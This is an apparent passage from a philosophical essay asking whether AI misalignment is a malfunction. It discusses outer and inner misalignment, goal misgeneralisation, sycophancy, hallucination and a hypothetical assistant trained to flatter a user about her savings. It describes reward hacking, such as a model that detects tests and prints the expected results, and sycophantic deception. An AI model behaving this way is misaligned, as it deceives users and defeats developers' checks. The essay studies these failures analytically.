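Even when everyone agrees on what the developers wanted, a model can depart from it for different reasons. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) summarizes a distinction that Evan Hubinger and others drew. *Outer misalignment* is a mismatch between the training objective and what the developers wanted. *Inner misalignment* is a mismatch between the training objective and the objective the trained model pursues.

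A call centre that wants satisfied customers but pays its staff per call has the human equivalent of outer misalignment. The staff hang up quickly because the pay rewards it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar result in an experiment with AI systems. Feedback on the systems' answers made them better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

A system engages in *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking*, when it finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving the intended goal. "Specification" here means the objective used in training or testing, not a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec. For example, a model that earns points for passing automated tests might write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. Guessing on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers is a milder case.

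The standard example of inner misalignment comes from a video game. Researchers trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Pierucci and colleagues mention a similar result with a language model, Gopher, which had learned to output questions about unknown values before working out an expression. It output a needless question even when an expression contained no unknowns.

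They also discuss a more speculative form of inner misalignment, *mesa-optimisation*. Training might produce a model that itself searches for the actions that best serve some objective, and this objective might differ from the one used in training. They argue that a compact search procedure could handle many varied tasks with fewer parameters than storing a separate response for each. Hallucination and sycophancy can both occur without mesa-optimisation.

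Most sycophancy that comes from raters' preferences is outer misalignment, because the developers wanted accurate or sound answers but the reward was higher for agreement. On most of the prompts Shapira and colleagues tested, however, the reward models scored correction higher. If an assistant goes along with a user's mistake on one of those prompts, it is giving the response its reward model scores lower.

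The assistant may then have misgeneralised. If users were usually right during training, "agree with the user" and "give the correct answer" would have earned nearly the same reward, just as running to the end of the level earned the same reward as reaching the coin. Or the assistant may have been unable to tell that the user was wrong. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could ask it the same question without the user's opinion. If it answers correctly, it had the knowledge and didn't use it.

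Hallucination divides in a similar way. If training gave no credit for saying "I don't know", an invented title suggests outer misalignment. The pretraining objective also differs from the developers' goal, because the objective is to predict text, while the developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful information. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, it failed to do what its training had selected it to do, which was to decline to answer.

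That failure might be inner misalignment or limited ability. The agent in the video game could have reached the coin, but Claude may have had no better sign of whether it knew Karpathy's papers than the familiarity of his name. I would call that a poor detector rather than a wrong goal, because nothing suggests that Claude was aiming at familiar names the way the agent was aiming at the end of the level. The case for inner misalignment would be stronger if the model internally represented the answer as false and gave it anyway.

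A model with only outer misalignment does what training selected it to do, but fails at what its developers intended. A model with inner misalignment seems to fail at both, though the video game shows that what training selected for can be unclear. The program that gave out rewards checked for the coin, so its designers would say that training selected for reaching the coin. But the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's history fits "run to the end" equally well. The history of the magnetic bacteria is ambiguous in the same way. If history alone fixes a selected function, it may not determine whether the agent malfunctioned when the coin moved.

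### How official documents classify the two behaviours

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread use across society. They define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, resulting in wrong or harmful outputs or disruption. Their chapter on malfunctions lists hallucination first in its table of reliability problems. Their examples include legal precedents that don't exist and the false bereavement fare policy that led Air Canada to lose its case.

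Sycophancy is not in that table. They discuss it under manipulation, in the chapter on malicious use, and under risks to human autonomy, in the chapter on systemic risks. Yet the flattering update to GPT-4o fits their definition of a malfunction, since it didn't behave as OpenAI intended and gave people bad advice. They probably grouped the material by the kind of harm rather than by whether anything had failed. They do acknowledge that AI can manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example when a company has optimised a product to hold users' attention.

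The chapter on malfunctions also covers misalignment, but mainly as a possible cause of people losing control of a powerful AI system. A reader could easily conclude that hallucination is a malfunction, that misalignment is a more serious one, and that sycophancy is neither a malfunction nor a form of misalignment.

Anthropic classifies the behaviours differently in different system cards, the documents in which a company describes a model and its safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists sycophancy in its alignment assessment, alongside topics such as the model's ability to sabotage work, and lists tests of honesty separately. In the summary of the later card for Claude Sonnet 5, it puts both behaviours under "Alignment assessment" and reports marked improvement in both since Sonnet 4.6.

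None of these classifications is good evidence about function. A laboratory has to put its results under some heading, and hallucination could reasonably go under honesty, reliability or alignment. But the choice of heading can affect what people do about the behaviour.

### What the labels change

If a company treats a behaviour as a reliability problem, it will probably test for it with questions that have known answers. Bengio and colleagues, for example, use SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, to show how often models state facts correctly. Such a test can miss sycophancy completely, because its questions don't include a user's opinion. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their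 benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A company that classes sycophancy as an alignment problem is more likely to test models with conversations in which the user is wrong, upset or insistent.

Labels can also affect which cases get counted. Bengio and colleagues define incident reporting as documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system "has failed or been misused" in a potentially harmful way. A legal precedent that a chatbot invents for a lawyer clearly qualifies. But suppose a man invests his savings in a hopeless business after a chatbot praises it. He didn't misuse the chatbot, and if the company says it was working as trained, an official might decide that it hadn't failed either. If an incident register left out such cases, recorded harm could fall as hallucinations became rarer, even if flattery was doing as much damage as before.

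The remedies differ as well. Bengio and colleagues mention treating hallucination with *retrieval-augmented generation*, which gives a model information from an external database, and with further training on factual accuracy. A database would not have helped GPT-4 when it gave up its correct answer about rice production. They also mention training models to be truthful as a remedy for manipulation, but add that developers must define truth and that the training can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. Their suggestions for protecting human autonomy include teaching people to use AI well and "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its employees depend on AI too much. Those measures rely on users to guard against flattery and don't change the model.

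For a developer, it matters more where the fault entered than whether its name is "malfunction" or "misalignment".

| Diagnosis | Example | What is likely to help | What is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer misalignment | The assistant gives way because the reward favoured agreement | Changing the reward | More training with the same reward |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The assistant learned to follow users because they were usually right | Training on cases in which users are wrong | More cases in which users are right |
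| Limited ability | The assistant can't tell that it doesn't know a title | A search tool, or better ways to detect uncertainty | Telling it to be honest |

### Is misalignment simply malfunction?

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, come close to saying that an alignment failure must be a malfunction. They divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction". In misalignment, a system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, depart from what people intended. In a pure malfunction, the system stops working as intended although its goals are not at fault.

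Stix and colleagues' example of a pure malfunction is a fault that users found in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When someone asked what a certain string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. Stix and colleagues attribute this to how extremely rare the string is. Nobody would say that the model had a goal of explaining "distribute". They argue that such faults could still occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

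So malfunction and misalignment can't be the same thing, because some malfunctions involve no misalignment. A chatbot that invents a title because it can't tell when it doesn't know something may be another example. The more plausible proposal is that every case of misalignment is a malfunction.

A thing can have a malfunction before it fails, so misalignment could still be a malfunction in a model that never misbehaves because the situation that would trigger it never arises.

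The proposal works well as long as the standard for both is what the developer intends. A model with outer misalignment then fails at its intended function because its training objective was wrong, and one with inner misalignment fails because it learned something other than the objective. But the definitions of alignment also mention values, norms and welfare, which can conflict with what the developer intends.

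### An assistant built to flatter

Suppose a company finds that people renew their subscriptions more often when its assistant praises them. It writes an internal specification instructing the assistant to admire users' plans and take their side in quarrels. It trains the assistant with a reward that matches the specification exactly, and tests confirm that the trained assistant follows it. When a subscriber called Anna asks whether she should put her savings into a café on a street that already has four, the assistant calls the idea inspired.

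There is no outer misalignment, since the reward captured what the company wanted, and no inner misalignment, since the assistant learned what the reward favoured. The assistant performs both its intended function and its selected function. Yet it wrongs Anna, who wanted an opinion she could use, by giving her an answer that served to keep her subscribed. She would be wronged even if the café prospered, because the company would still have treated her decision about her savings as an opportunity to please her.

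If the assistant is misaligned because it works against Anna's interests, and a thing's function is whatever its maker intends, then the assistant is misaligned without malfunctioning. Anyone who wants to keep the proposal must deny that the assistant is misaligned or argue that its function comes from something other than its maker's intentions.

One can consistently deny that the assistant is misaligned. In the terms of *Aligned with Whom*, it has direct alignment with the company but lacks social alignment. One could reserve "alignment" for direct alignment and describe the assistant as a well-made product with a bad purpose, like a burglar's lock pick. This saves the proposal that every misaligned system malfunctions, but narrows it to little more than the claim that a system fails when it doesn't do what its developer wants. Calling an assistant "aligned" would then give Anna no reason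 to trust it.

Under Bengio and colleagues' definition of malfunction, which refers to what the developer *or user* intends, Anna's assistant did malfunction, because she wanted an honest opinion. But a user's private wishes are a poor guide to function, since some users want only praise. The company's advertising is a better guide. If the company advertises an assistant that is "always on your side" and provides one, Anna's assistant did not malfunction by that standard.

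Even then, someone may have a complaint. An adult who knowingly pays for admiration may not be wronged by it, but a child might not understand the arrangement. And if the assistant encourages a user to stop speaking to their brother during a family quarrel, the brother never agreed to that.

### The role of an assistant

The best reply appeals to the product's role. Suppose a clinic pays its doctors for every scan they order, and one of them orders scans that her patients don't need. She does what the clinic wants, but she is failing as a doctor, because a clinic can't decide on its own what doctors are for. Similarly, the company can decide what its assistant does, but perhaps not what counts as assisting someone.

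*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports a view of this kind, arguing that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with "the normative ideal of an assistant" rather than an individual's preferences. A machine can learn standards such as harmlessness from people's ratings, but the ratings are not the target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that assistants should be loyal to their users but not too loyal, and sensitive to the interests and needs of others. An assistant that praises Anna's café to keep her subscription falls short of the ideal of an assistant, and one that always takes the user's side in a quarrel is too loyal.

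If the assistant's function comes from this role, then it malfunctions even though it works as the company intended. Being bad at a role isn't always a malfunction, as the rude waiter shows. But a defender of the proposal could reply that the waiter is a person, while the assistant is a product that exists only to fill the role.

Judging an assistant by its role need not bring in a moral standard, if the role consists of what people in a society happen to expect. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* separates socially enforced norms from moral judgements, and an anthropologist can report what a society expects of butlers without approving of it. On this reading, "assistants give honest advice" describes our customs, and a flattering assistant departs from them.

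But customs change. If every company sold flattering assistants for twenty years, until customers expected nothing else, flattery would become part of the role. Anna's assistant would then be performing its function well, although she would be no better off. We may already have too few settled customs about chatbots to define their role by them. *Aligned with Whom* observes that misalignment can arise because existing norms are insufficient to deal with a new kind of harm to others, as well as because operators break the norms that exist. Anyone who insists that flattery would still be a failure has to say what assistants *ought* to do, whatever people expect, and that standard is a moral one or at least depends on one.

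The other candidate is the user's interests. Saying that Anna needs accurate information about the café is not obviously a moral judgement, just as saying that a plant needs water is not. But a user's interests alone do not determine a system's function. A slot machine that keeps its programmed share of the money is working properly, even though it is bad for the people who play it. If it started paying out on every spin, it would be malfunctioning, although the players would benefit. To treat Anna's assistant differently, we need a reason why her interests determine its function when the gambler's don't determine the machine's. The natural reason is that the company invited her to rely on the assistant's advice and that it is wrong to exploit this, which brings back the moral standard.

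One could accept this, since definitions of alignment that mention values or welfare may already include moral standards. But we would then have to decide that the assistant wrongs Anna before we could say that it malfunctions, so the malfunction could not explain why it is misaligned. It seems clearer to say that the assistant works but that the company should not have built it.

Another reason to distinguish alignment failures from malfunctions is that they can need different remedies. If a model flatters people against its developer's wishes, better methods for making models do what developers want should reduce the flattery. The same methods would make Anna's assistant flatter her more reliably, because the company wants it to. Reducing that flattery would require changing what the company wants, for instance by passing a law or telling its customers how the assistant works.
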